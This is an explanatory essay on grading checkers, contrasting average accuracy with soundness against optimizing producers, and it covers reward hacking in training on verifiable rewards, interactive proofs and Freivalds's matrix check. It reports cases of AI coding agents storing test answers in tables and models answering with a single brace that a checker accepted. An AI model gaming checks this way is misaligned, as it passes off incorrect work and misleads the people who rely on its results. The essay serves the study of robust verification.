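# Checkers that are accurate on honest outputs and checkers that stay sound against an optimizing producer

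## Producers, checkers and two ways to grade a check

A checker is a procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a piece of work. Software test suites, programs that verify mathematical proofs, language models that mark other models' answers and human raters are all checkers. People use them because the property they care about is usually impractical to inspect directly. One can grade a checker by how often its verdict is right on the work it normally receives, or by whether anyone could produce wrong work that it accepts. The same checker can do very well by the first standard and very badly by the second, and this difference matters more in practice since AI developers began to train models on checkers' verdicts.

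Someone poses a task, and a producer, which may be a person, a program or a trained model, makes an output. The output is correct if it has the property that the check is meant to establish, whether or not the checker can see that property. The checker examines all or part of the output and gives a verdict. In the theory of interactive proofs, the branch of computer science that studies such exchanges formally, the producer is called the prover and the checker is called the verifier. Machine-learning researchers have borrowed the term "verifier".

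Checkers usually examine only part of what matters. A test suite runs a program on dozens of inputs out of an unlimited number. In *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of a family of open language models, the checker for one set of school mathematics problems extracts the final number from an answer and compares it with the known solution, so the reasoning does not affect the verdict. A human rater may have only a few minutes to assess a long document.

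### A sorting program and three lists

Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts any list of whole numbers in ascending order. The checker runs the program on three lists, [3, 1, 2], [10, 7] and [4, 4, 0], and accepts it if the results are [1, 2, 3], [7, 10] and [0, 4, 4]. But the program is correct only if it sorts every list of whole numbers.

A careful programmer who has never seen the three lists writes a sorting routine. The usual mistakes are comparing in the wrong direction, losing a repeated number or stopping one item early, and each makes at least one of the three results wrong. A mistake that shows only on an empty list would get through, but such mistakes are rare, so if this programmer's code passes, it is nearly always right.

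A program that does no sorting can also pass. It stores the answers for the three test lists in a table, returns the stored answer when it recognises the input, and returns any other list unchanged. The tests and the standard for passing are the same, but because the output was produced differently, a pass no longer provides the same evidence that the program can sort. More tests of the same kind would not fix this, because a longer table can pass any fixed set of tests whose answers the producer can find out.

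Programs like this exist in practice. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who breed programs by simulated evolution, describes how MIT Lincoln Labs tried a repair tool named GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests measured whether the output numbers were in order. GenProg changed the program to always return an empty list, which is never out of order. For *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents build whole software systems against a set of visible tests, then ran a second, hidden set. One agent, asked for a C compiler, put the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

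### Two errors, and who makes the output

A false acceptance occurs when the checker accepts an output that is not correct, as with the stored table. In a false rejection the checker turns away an output that is correct: a sound sorting program, say, that prints its results with semicolons where the test expects commas. Rule-based checkers of mathematics answers commit many errors of this second kind. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, cite an analysis in which more than 38% of the answers that such a checker had marked wrong were in fact right. (That is a share of the rejections. The share of right answers that the checker rejected is a different number.)

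Cai and colleagues treat the two errors as a noisy channel. A wrong answer passes with one fixed probability and a right answer fails with another, whatever the answer looks like. This assumption lets them correct the reward with a formula. It fits the sorting test badly because that test isn't random. The stored table always passes, and a routine that sorts backwards never does. Cai and colleagues concede that errors in real use can depend on content, though they report that their corrections also held up in experiments where the noise broke the assumption. They cite false acceptance rates of 35% to 66.8% for language-model judges when a wrong answer opens with a stock phrase promising to solve the problem step by step. Whether a producer's wrong answers are accepted at those rates depends on whether it has learned to use the phrase, so a false acceptance rate describes a checker together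 with a producer, not the checker alone.

An output is honest if its producer was trying to be correct, without regard to the checker's weaknesses, though it may well contain mistakes. A producer is optimizing if selection, training or design has pushed its outputs towards what the checker accepts.

The second definition doesn't require the producer to intend to deceive. GenProg kept whichever variants passed more tests, and an empty list passed. The table-based compiler was also selected by test score. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure around the agent ranked candidates by visible score and so selected the table. Zhao and colleagues found that such deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, good enough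 to pass that feature's test, and the pieces failed when a hidden test combined them. One such database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It is doubtful that this counts as cheating, since a weak programmer who had never seen the tests might leave the same faults. The gap between visible and hidden scores isn't enough to distinguish code fitted to the tests from code that is merely weak, but in both cases the visible score overstates how much of the program works.

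A checker's mistakes can also turn an honest attempt into an optimized one. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three commercial coding agents 154 programming problems and the file that held most of the test cases. On the 145 problems with sound tests, the agents hard-coded answers to particular test cases in 0% to 2.1% of attempts. The other nine problems had faulty tests, which accepted only one of several valid outputs or contradicted the problem statement. On those nine, the agents hard-coded answers in four, three and two cases. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the result makes sense because hard-coding may be the only way to pass tests that reject correct programs.

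Selecting among samples, training on the checker's verdicts and deliberately attacking the checker all favour whatever the checker accepts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) reports controlled experiments on flawed checkers for mathematics answers, structured tool calls and code. Exploiting the flaws through plain search, a small-scale form of reinforcement learning or a limited number of trial queries produced outputs with high reward and low correctness in each case.

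### Training on verdicts, and choosing by them

The training method that matters most here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that *Tulu 3* introduced. The model samples several answers to a problem, and an automated check gives each one a reward, usually 1 if it passes and 0 if it does not (*Tulu 3* used 10 and 0). The training algorithm adjusts the model to make accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a widely known version, in which the model produces 16 answers to each question. The algorithm weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of the 16 pass, and only the 1 or 0 counts, each passing answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. An answer that passes by mistake gets the same +1.7 as a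 correct one, because correctness affects the weight only through the check's verdict.

Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged. It draws n outputs, runs the checker on all of them and keeps the one the checker ranks highest. In the sorting task, this could mean asking a model for a hundred programs and keeping one that passes the three tests. The model and the selection step together form an optimizing producer, even if all hundred programs were honest attempts. For this procedure, the checker needs to rank better outputs above worse ones. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measures this with selection error, the probability that, given two outputs of different true quality, the checker ranks the worse one higher, with ties counting one half. The task was to explain why an access-control rule had allowed or blocked a request, and the true reasons could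 be computed exactly. One checker looked only at whether the explanation named the right decision. It judged the decisions correctly, but its selection error was 0.504, so it was no better than chance at picking the more faithful explanation.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is the usual name for what happens when training raises the measured reward while performance on the intended task falls or fails to follow. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. They compare policies, a policy being the rule by which a system chooses what to do, and give each policy two expected returns: one under the proxy reward that the system is trained on, one under the true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

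$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Their example is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms but is rewarded only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning just the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. The sorting test also gives such a pair. Suppose one policy submits the work of careful programmers, and of every 100 programs, 90 pass and 88 are correct. A second policy always submits the stored table. The test ranks the second policy higher because the table passes every time, even though it is never correct.

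Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, apply the definition to training on a checker's verdicts. The proxy is the probability that the checker accepts an output, and the true return is the probability that the output is correct. They assume that the checker never rejects correct work, which real checkers do, because this simplifies the arithmetic. If p is the acceptance probability and q is the hacked share, the fraction of accepted outputs that are incorrect, then correct outputs make up p(1 − q) of the total. Suppose acceptance rises from 60% to 90% while the hacked share rises from 10% to 50%. Someone watching only the reward would see steady improvement, even though correct outputs fall from 54% to 45% of the total.

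Trained models also sometimes list answers instead of giving a rule. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked language models to find a rule that separates eastbound from westbound trains, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tested only whether the proposed rule labeled the listed trains correctly. Models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, sometimes just listed which trains go east. Models without such training, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, never did so in these tests. Model families differ in much besides their training rewards, but a controlled training run in which only the checker varied also suggests that the rewards led to the listing.

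Skalse and colleagues' definition is very strict. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies alike or one of them is constant. Almost every proxy is therefore hackable, but they stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice, because training may never come near the pair of policies that makes it hackable. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that such a restrictive condition is of little use and that a definition should first require a reasonable proxy. Training a system on the exact opposite of the true reward lowers the true reward, yet few people would call that hacking. Their alternative, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates formally, starts from a reference policy under which proxy and true reward correlate. Hacking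 occurs if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. With the careful programmers as the reference, the stored table also counts as hacking under this definition.

The dispute is partly about which question to ask. Skalse and colleagues ask whether a bad case exists anywhere, while Laidlaw and colleagues ask what happens when something maximizes a proxy that worked well on ordinary behaviour. Two similar questions apply to checkers. The first is how often the checker is right on its usual inputs, which depends on what those inputs are. For the three lists and the careful programmers, the invented figures above give 98 times in 100, if every correct program passes. The second is what the worst output the checker can accept is, which depends on which producers are considered. If they include anyone who has seen the three lists, the worst program that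 can pass the sorting test is one that cannot sort. The formal version of this second question is the soundness condition of interactive proofs, which limits false acceptance for every producer in a stated class.

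## Average accuracy: what it measures and what it leaves open

Like the sorting test's 98 right verdicts in 100, every figure for average accuracy belongs to a particular stream of work. Let D be the distribution from which tasks and outputs come. For an output y to a task x, let V(x, y) be 1 if the checker accepts and 0 if it rejects, and let c(x, y) be 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is not. Average accuracy is the probability that the two agree:

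$$A=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[V(x,y)=c(x,y)]=p(1-r)+(1-p)(1-f).$$

Here p is the share of outputs in D that are correct, whereas in the earlier arithmetic on reward hacking it was the acceptance probability. The false-rejection rate r is the share of correct outputs that the checker rejects, and the false-acceptance rate f is the share of incorrect outputs that it accepts.

Someone who relies on the checker usually wants a different number: the chance that an output is correct, given that it passed. A fraction p(1 − r) of all outputs is correct and passes, and a fraction (1 − p)f is incorrect and passes. The correct share of accepted outputs is therefore

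$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)f}.$$

Statisticians call this share precision and 1 − r recall. One minus the precision is the hacked share, but that name is misleading here because there may have been no hacking.

A checker with f = r = 1% has an accuracy of 99% whatever p is. If half of the outputs are correct, 99% of the accepted ones are correct. If only 1 output in 10,000 is correct, a million outputs include 100 correct ones, and the checker accepts 99 of them. It also accepts 1% of the 999,900 incorrect ones, which is 9,999, so only about 1% of the outputs it accepts are correct. This share fell because the tasks became harder, although nobody attacked the checker and its accuracy is still 99%.

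Acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by (1 − r)/f, where r is the rate of rejecting correct outputs and f is the rate of accepting incorrect ones. For this checker the factor is 99, so even odds become 99 to 1, but odds of 1 to 9,999 become only about 1 to 101. For 99% of accepted outputs to be correct at those lower starting odds, f would have to fall to about one in a million, while lowering r would barely help. Accuracy is a poor guide when correct outputs are this rare, because a checker that rejected everything would be 99.99% accurate.

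Values of p this low are plausible for research problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five AI systems 68 open conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four systems resolved none. If every system had submitted one claimed solution to every problem, 2 of 340 would have been right, and a checker with a 1% error rate would have accepted those two and about three wrong ones. The benchmark counted only formally verified solutions, meaning proofs written in a language that a program can check line by line.

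### When the average is the right measure

Average accuracy is the right measure if the producer's outputs do not depend on the checker and D matches the outputs the checker will see in use. A school that marks last year's answer sheets by machine meets both conditions if it measured the machine's errors on a random sample of those sheets. The pupils wrote their answers without knowing about the machine and cannot change them now. The school can then work out how many wrong marks to expect and whether checking by hand is worth the effort.

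The second condition can fail even if the first holds. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer the same problems and then judge the answers without seeing the solutions. No model was trying to fool another. When Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, judged mathematics answers, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers from the small Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong ones made a mistake early and reasoned consistently from it, which left the judge few signs of error.

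If half of the answers are correct in both cases and r is 10%, acceptance raises the chance that an answer is correct from 50% to 74% for the weak model, but only to 52% for the strong one. Zhou and colleagues found a related effect when GPT-4o filtered two Google models' answers to fairly easy mathematics problems. The larger model led the smaller by 10.3 percentage points before filtering and by 2.5 afterwards.

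Problem difficulty mainly affected r. Judges often work out their own answer and compare, and on hard problems that answer is more often wrong. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report a false-rejection rate in these experiments of 49% on the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% on the easiest. The example above, in which f and r stayed at 1% as the tasks became harder, was therefore generous to the checker. However, these judges had no reference answer, and Gupta and Joshi treat it as a hypothesis, not yet measured, that checkers with a reference answer drift in the same way during training.

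### What checker benchmarks sample

To benchmark a checker, researchers collect outputs, usually from existing models, label each as correct or incorrect by some more trusted means, and count how often the checker's verdict matches the label. Zhou and colleagues sampled 64 answers per problem from each model and kept eight, four correct and four incorrect where the sample allowed it, so p is about one half by design. This is a sensible way to compare checkers, because otherwise a hard problem would supply almost no correct answers and an easy one almost no mistakes. Their summary score, the average of 1 − r and 1 − f, does not depend on p. But the precision measured on such a set applies only when about half of the outputs are correct, and anyone who wants the precision in use has to put their own p into the formula.

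The labels have errors too. For mathematics, the more trusted method used to label answers typically compares the model's answer with a reference answer, and either the reference or the comparison can be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, were faulty.

For a checker that will serve as a reward, a more important limit is that the mistakes in such a set come from existing models that were trying to answer and had not learned from that checker's verdicts. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies of checkers used in reinforcement learning and found that almost every error rate came from a fixed set of outputs, whereas outputs change continually during training.

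### A more accurate checker and a worse reward

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured checkers on fixed data and then trained a model on the verdicts of several of them. For the fixed data, the researchers took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets and collected two answers to each problem, 8,000 in all. GPT-4o labelled every answer by comparing it with the reference answer. Two people repeated the labelling for 1,000 examples and agreed closely with GPT-4o (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

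Three of the checkers apply hand-written rules. The simplest, which ships with the training library VERL, mostly compares strings, while the Qwen-Math and Hugging Face checkers also parse mathematical notation. On answers from a strong reasoning model, about 99% or more of the answers each checker accepted were correct. But they also rejected some correct answers, such as 45° where the reference answer was π/4. The VERL checker recognised 86% of correct answers on average, and the other two about 92% to 93%. The checkers recognised a smaller share of correct answers when the answers came from stronger models, and only 35% to 58% on a set of general science questions.

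Language models can recognise equivalent answers more flexibly than rules can, so Huang and colleagues tried them on the answers that the Hugging Face rules had not accepted. They tested general-purpose models and models trained specifically for checking, including one of their own. To make it, they had a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters judge answers, then fine-tuned it on the verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. On the answers the rules had not accepted, fine-tuning raised the model's average precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

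The same two checkers had a precision of about 0.98 on the full set, which includes the leftovers. Part of the difference follows from the formula, because p, the share of answers that are correct, was low among the leftovers. Random guessing has a precision equal to p, and it averaged 0.17 on the leftovers, so only about one in six was correct. The leftovers were probably also harder to judge.

For training, Huang and colleagues combined the two kinds of checker. The rules checked each answer first, and a language model rechecked only the answers the rules rejected. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on these verdicts and tested it on separate benchmarks. The scores below are from each run's best checkpoint.

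| Checker used as reward | Precision / recall on leftover answers | Trained on DeepscaleR (mathematics) | Trained on Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | Trained on WebInstruct-Verified (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | – | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules + small model, not fine-tuned | 0.68 / 0.49 | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules + the same model, fine-tuned | 0.73 / 0.62 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
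| Rules + general-verifier | 0.90 / 0.86 | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

Fine-tuning had made the small model a better judge of fixed answers but a worse reward. On Skywork-OR1 and on the science questions, the model trained on its verdicts did worse than the one trained on rules alone, and on science it ended slightly below where it had started. Even the 55.6 on DeepscaleR overstates the result, because it comes from before the collapse. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o mark answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's marks fell steeply. The trained model had begun to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long gibberish, and the checker judged that these matched the reference answer.

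The scores don't include the spread over repeated runs, so a gap such as 57.3 against 57.0 means little. The evidence of hacking is much firmer, because the hacking appeared on all three training sets and we don't need GPT-4o's judgment to see that a lone brace doesn't answer a mathematics problem.

Fixed data could hardly have revealed this weakness, because the false-acceptance rate f is an average over the incorrect outputs in D, weighted by how often each kind occurs. In later tests the fine-tuned checker accepted 29.5% of answers that consisted of an empty symbol, such as a brace. If one incorrect answer in 10,000 were of that kind, these answers would add only 0.003 percentage points to f. Models almost never answer this way when attempting a problem, so the fine-tuning examples gave the checker little training in rejecting such answers, and the test set barely tested for it. Existing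 bounds on how common such answers can become under optimization assume a limit on how far the producer can move away from D.

The later tests used 13 kinds of planted wrong answer on 471 problems. General-verifier accepted 28.5% of one kind, which added an explanation to the wrong answer. xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, accepted at most about 1% of any of the main kinds. The two had the same precision on the leftover answers, and general-verifier had higher recall, so anyone choosing between them on fixed data would have picked general-verifier, even though it was easier to fool. When Huang and colleagues used xVerify-3B in training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's marking.

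Planted answers did not perfectly predict hacking during training either. The small model without fine-tuning accepted 23.6% of the empty symbols, yet the training run that used it showed no hacking. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to discover the flaw, in which case a stronger model might exploit it.

Accuracy on fixed data is some guide to how well a checker will work in training. For example, general-verifier was much more accurate than the fine-tuned model and also a better reward. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse and those that were at least 92% accurate improved it, but they conclude that accuracy predicts only coarsely whether training will help or harm a model.

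### Wrong proofs made to look convincing

An obvious response is to put harder mistakes into the test set. In *FormalRewardBench*, Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) did this for proofs in Lean 4, a proof assistant whose type checker accepts or rejects each proof. They wanted to know whether language models could provide a more informative reward than Lean's pass or fail, which gives no credit to a proof that fails only at its last step. The benchmark has 250 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect proof of the same competition-level theorem.

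Ulusan and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 produce the incorrect proofs using five methods they had designed. It made one small change to a valid proof, such as swapping two similar hypotheses; added comments to other models' failed proofs to defend the faulty reasoning; replaced the Lean proof with Python code; made errors typical of theorem-proving models; or wrote long, sophisticated-looking proofs that do not work. Except for the Python code, every incorrect proof had to be readable by Lean and still fail its check, so the labels are much more reliable than GPT-4o's opinion.

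Each judge saw every pair in both orders and scored only if it chose the correct proof both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 59.8%, but it had also written most of the errors, and it is hard to say whether that helped. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which specialises in writing Lean proofs, scored 9.4%. It chose the correct proof 94.9% of the time when that proof came first and 9.8% when it came second, so a benchmark that always put the correct proof first would have greatly overstated its accuracy.

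The score also depends on the mixture of errors. CompassJudger-14B, a model trained to compare answers, was right on all of the Python pairs and 2% of the pairs with long, elaborate proofs. Its overall score was 35.2%, but it would have been 19% without the Python pairs and 2% if the producer had written only long, elaborate failures. Ulusan and colleagues chose to include 50 pairs from each method, and this equal mixture is not based on how often each kind of incorrect proof occurs in practice.

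*FormalRewardBench* thus samples from a harder distribution, but that distribution is still fixed. Nobody searched for proofs that a particular judge would wrongly accept, and the pairs do not change in response to the judge's verdicts. Ulusan and colleagues leave open whether a better score on their benchmark would lead to better results in training.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring f and r on the trained model's own outputs, at the start and end of training, and adding adversarial tests. During training, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of the answers that the rules rejected to a small language model and estimate r from how many rejections it overturns. They do not estimate f this way, but treat every answer the rules accept as correct. Measuring f would require rechecking accepted answers with something more reliable than the checker.

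A high score on fixed data is evidence mainly about D, and a larger sample doesn't change that. If a checker accepts none of n incorrect outputs drawn at random from D, then f is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that f is below one in a million, as the example with p at 1 in 10,000 required, would take about three million labelled incorrect outputs. Even then, the checker might accept a lone brace every time if D produces one only once in a billion outputs.

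## Soundness against every prover

One standard from theoretical computer science does not depend on the distribution D. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) extends the definition of a proof to include interaction. It models this on a classroom, where a lecturer can answer questions as they come, while a book has to answer in advance every question a reader might raise. A prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with a verifier about a claim that both can see. The verifier's running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the claim's length, but the verifier may toss coins to choose its questions.

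### The two conditions

Let L be the set of all true claims of some kind. A verifier V and an honest prover P form an interactive proof system for L if they meet two conditions. Completeness concerns the true claims:

$$\text{for every } x\in L:\quad \Pr[V \text{ accepts } x \text{ after an exchange with } P]\;\ge\; c.$$

Soundness concerns the false ones:

$$\text{for every } x\notin L \text{ and every prover } P^*:\quad \Pr[V \text{ accepts } x \text{ after an exchange with } P^*]\;\le\; s.$$

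The number s is the soundness error. Holenstein and Künzler (2018) state the definition in this general form in *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, with c = 2/3 and s = 1/3 as default values. These loose values are enough because V can repeat the exchange with fresh coins and take the majority verdict. With these values, 250 repetitions bring both kinds of error below one in a million.

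V is fixed first, and soundness then covers every false claim and every prover, including provers designed with knowledge of V's program. The bound holds for each claim and prover separately, so it does not depend on how likely any of them is. The journal version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989), adds that V need not trust the prover or know its program, as long as V can trust the randomness of its own coin tosses.

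Completeness, by contrast, is a guarantee about only one prover, the honest prover, which follows a prescribed strategy without error. "Honest" is therefore stricter here than in "honest output". Another well-meaning prover might know that a claim is true and still fail to convince V.

A verifier can trivially meet either condition alone, since rejecting everything makes it perfectly sound and accepting everything makes it perfectly complete. If V meets both with c = 1, its average accuracy is at least 1 − s on every distribution of claims, provided that the true ones come with the honest prover's answers. High accuracy does not guarantee a small s, however. The sorting test gave the right verdict on 98 of 100 programs by careful programmers, but its soundness error is 1. A deterministic checker always has a soundness error of either 0 or 1, because any wrong output that passes once will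 pass every time.

An example from the 1985 paper shows how coin tosses can help a verifier catch a false claim, even from a prover with unlimited computing power. A number y is a square modulo m if the square of some whole number leaves remainder y when divided by m. Modulo 7, the numbers 1, 2 and 4 are squares and 3, 5 and 6 are not. Suppose the prover claims that y is not a square modulo 7. The verifier secretly picks a random r from 1 to 6 and tosses a coin. It sends the prover r² modulo 7 if the coin lands heads and y·r² modulo 7 if it lands tails. The prover then has to say how the coin landed.

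If y = 3, the claim is true. Heads produces a square and tails a non-square, so a prover that can tell them apart is right every time. If y = 2, the claim is false, and the message is a random square either way, equally likely to be 1, 2 or 4. It contains no information about the coin, so the prover can only guess. After 20 tosses, a false claim has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of surviving. Anyone can list the squares modulo 7. For a very large m whose factors are unknown, nobody knows a fast way to recognise squares, so the verifier could not settle the claim alone.

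### The definition already describes an optimizer

"Every prover" sounds like an endless list, but for each false claim one prover can stand for all of them. Because V's program is fixed, a prover with unlimited computing power can calculate how likely V is to accept after each message it might send. Write t for the messages so far, a for the prover's next message and q for V's reply. The best acceptance probability that any prover can still reach is

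$$\text{val}(t)=\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\,[\text{val}(t,a,q)],$$

where the value is 1 once V has accepted and 0 once V has rejected. The prover starts from the possible endings, works backwards, and always sends the message a that attains the maximum. Tossing coins would not help, since a prover that does so only mixes fixed strategies, and none of them does better. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a result by Feldman that, for settling which claims have interactive proofs, it is enough to consider deterministic provers with a moderate amount of memory.

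So the definition already assumes a producer that optimizes against the checker as well as possible. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) makes the same assumption for image classifiers. The prover shows the verifier a piece of a picture as evidence of what the picture contains, and an adversarial prover finds a convincing piece whenever one exists. A verifier that accepts a patch of water as evidence of a ship will recognise most ships, because most ships are on water, but a prover can fool it with a patch of water from a picture without a ship.

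Training a model on V's verdicts pushes up the acceptance probability. On a false claim, the highest value this probability can reach is the soundness error s, though training may stop far short of it. This limit applies to any single attempt and is the same for the trained model as for the untrained one.

### Checking a matrix product

Suppose a producer hands over three 1,000-by-1,000 matrices of whole numbers, A, B and C, and claims that C = AB. Each of the million entries of AB is a sum of 1,000 products, so recomputing them all by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. A faster check picks 1,000 entries at random, recomputes them, and accepts C if they all match.

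Suppose a bug in honest software has spoiled 1% of the entries. The check misses the bug only if all 1,000 picks land on good entries, which has a probability of about 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.004%, so it catches the bug 99.996% of the time. Now suppose a producer has altered a single entry. The check catches the change only if it picks that entry, which has a probability of 1,000 in a million, or 0.1%. The checker's soundness error is therefore 99.9%, even though it would seem almost perfect if measured on the output of buggy software.

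Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much better check in the 1970s. The checker tosses 1,000 coins to make a vector r of zeros and ones. It computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and compares A(Br) with Cr, without ever computing AB. Each round takes three matrix-vector products, each with at most a million multiplications, so 20 rounds take at most 60 million. Saving work is part of the purpose, and *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) requires the verifier to use less computation than any known algorithm for computing the property itself.

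If C = AB, the two vectors agree for every r, so the check never rejects a correct product. If C is wrong, the matrix E = AB − C has at least one entry that is not zero. Call this entry e, and let it stand in row i and column j. The check accepts only if every entry of Er is zero, and for row i this means

$$e\,r_j+\sum_{k\neq j}E_{ik}\,r_k=0.$$

Once every coin except the one for $r_j$ has landed, the sum over the other columns is a fixed number S. The left side equals S if the last coin gives 0 and S + e if it gives 1. Since e is not zero, S and S + e cannot both be zero, so at most one outcome of the last coin lets the wrong C pass. This is true however the other coins landed, so a wrong C passes a round with probability at most 1/2. The probability that it passes 20 rounds with fresh vectors is at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

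A single altered entry in column j passes a round exactly when $r_j$ = 0, which happens half the time. The change that almost always escaped the sampling check is therefore still the producer's best option. Two altered entries in different rows and columns pass only a quarter of the rounds. Random sampling detects a wrong entry only if it picks that entry, whereas each entry of Cr sums about half of a row of C, so half of all possible tests detect a single wrong entry.

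A few lines of algebra thus establish a false-acceptance rate that would take millions of labelled outputs to confirm from data, and the proof also covers wrong matrices that no sample would contain. It doesn't limit the hacked share, however, because if a producer submits only wrong matrices, the checker accepts very few of them but everything it accepts is wrong.

### When the producer knows the coins

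The derivation requires C to be fixed before the last coin is flipped. A producer that knows r beforehand can change any entry in a column j of C where $r_j$ = 0, and the wrong C passes with certainty.

Using 20 vectors does not help if the producer knows all of them. The producer can find a row of 1,000 numbers, not all zero, whose product with each vector is zero. This means solving 20 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns, which always have a nonzero solution, even if all but 21 of the numbers must be zero. Adding this row to any row of C does not change the result of any of the 20 comparisons. To rule out every such change with vectors the producer knows, the checker would need 1,000 linearly independent vectors, and applying them all would take more work than recomputing AB.

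Reusing r is also unsafe, even if it is kept secret, when the producer learns the verdicts. A producer that alters one entry in a new column each time needs two attempts on average to find a column where the change passes, and it can alter that column freely from then on.

The checker needs to withhold r only until it has C, and can then make r public. In the protocol for squares, the coin must stay secret, because a prover that saw it could simply report it. László Babai independently devised a version of interactive proofs, the Arthur–Merlin games, in which the prover sees all the verifier's coin tosses. Goldwasser and Sipser later showed that any kind of claim that has an interactive proof with secret coins also has one with public coins, according to Goldwasser and colleagues.

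The three lists of the sorting test are like an r that the producer knows in advance. Drawing new lists for every program would defeat the stored table, but it would not give a bound like Freivalds's. A program that goes wrong on one particular list fails only if the checker draws that list, whereas a wrong matrix product fails Freivalds's check for at least half of the possible choices of r.

### Software that may be wrong in any way

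Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, applied the same requirement to checkers for ordinary software. Their checker decides whether to believe a program P's answer to a yes-or-no problem on one input x, and it may run P on other inputs of its choice. In Holenstein and Künzler's formal definition, the checker must, with high probability, output the right answer for x if P is correct on every input, and either the right answer or a complaint no matter what program P is.

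The second condition applies whether P is wrong because of a typing error, a faulty chip or sabotage. In *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems*, a thesis about networks of unreliable computers, Beaver (1990) explains why one can treat accidents and attacks alike. A reliable system should withstand the worst possible failure, "which is best regarded as a malicious attack".

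A program decides whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points. Suppose it outputs that networks G and H are different. To test this, the checker tosses a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the labels of the chosen network, and asks the program whether the result is the same as G. If G and H are different, a correct program answers yes exactly when the checker chose G. If they are the same, a shuffled copy of G looks like a shuffled copy of H, so the program's answers match the coin toss only half of the time.

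Suppose instead that the program answers that G and H are the same. The checker then uses further questions to build a matching between their points, one pair at a time. It inspects the finished matching directly, so it doesn't have to assume that any of the answers were correct.

The guarantee covers only x, and the program may still be wrong on unchecked inputs. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes program checking as a compromise between verifying a program, which is hard, and testing it, which gives no mathematical guarantee. A proof of correctness covers every input, but someone has to redo it whenever the program changes. A program checker does not depend on the program's code, so it still works after a rewrite. *iSMC* (2026), a recent tool in this tradition, is a model checker, a program that examines whether a system meets its specification. It certifies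 its results interactively, with the software as the prover.

### Provers with limited computing power

No real producer has unlimited computing power. In 1988 Gilles Brassard, David Chaum and Claude Crépeau proposed protocols that are sound only against provers with realistic resources, which theorists now call arguments to distinguish them from proofs. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) defines the two identically, except that a proof must be sound against every prover and an argument only against provers that run in polynomial time.

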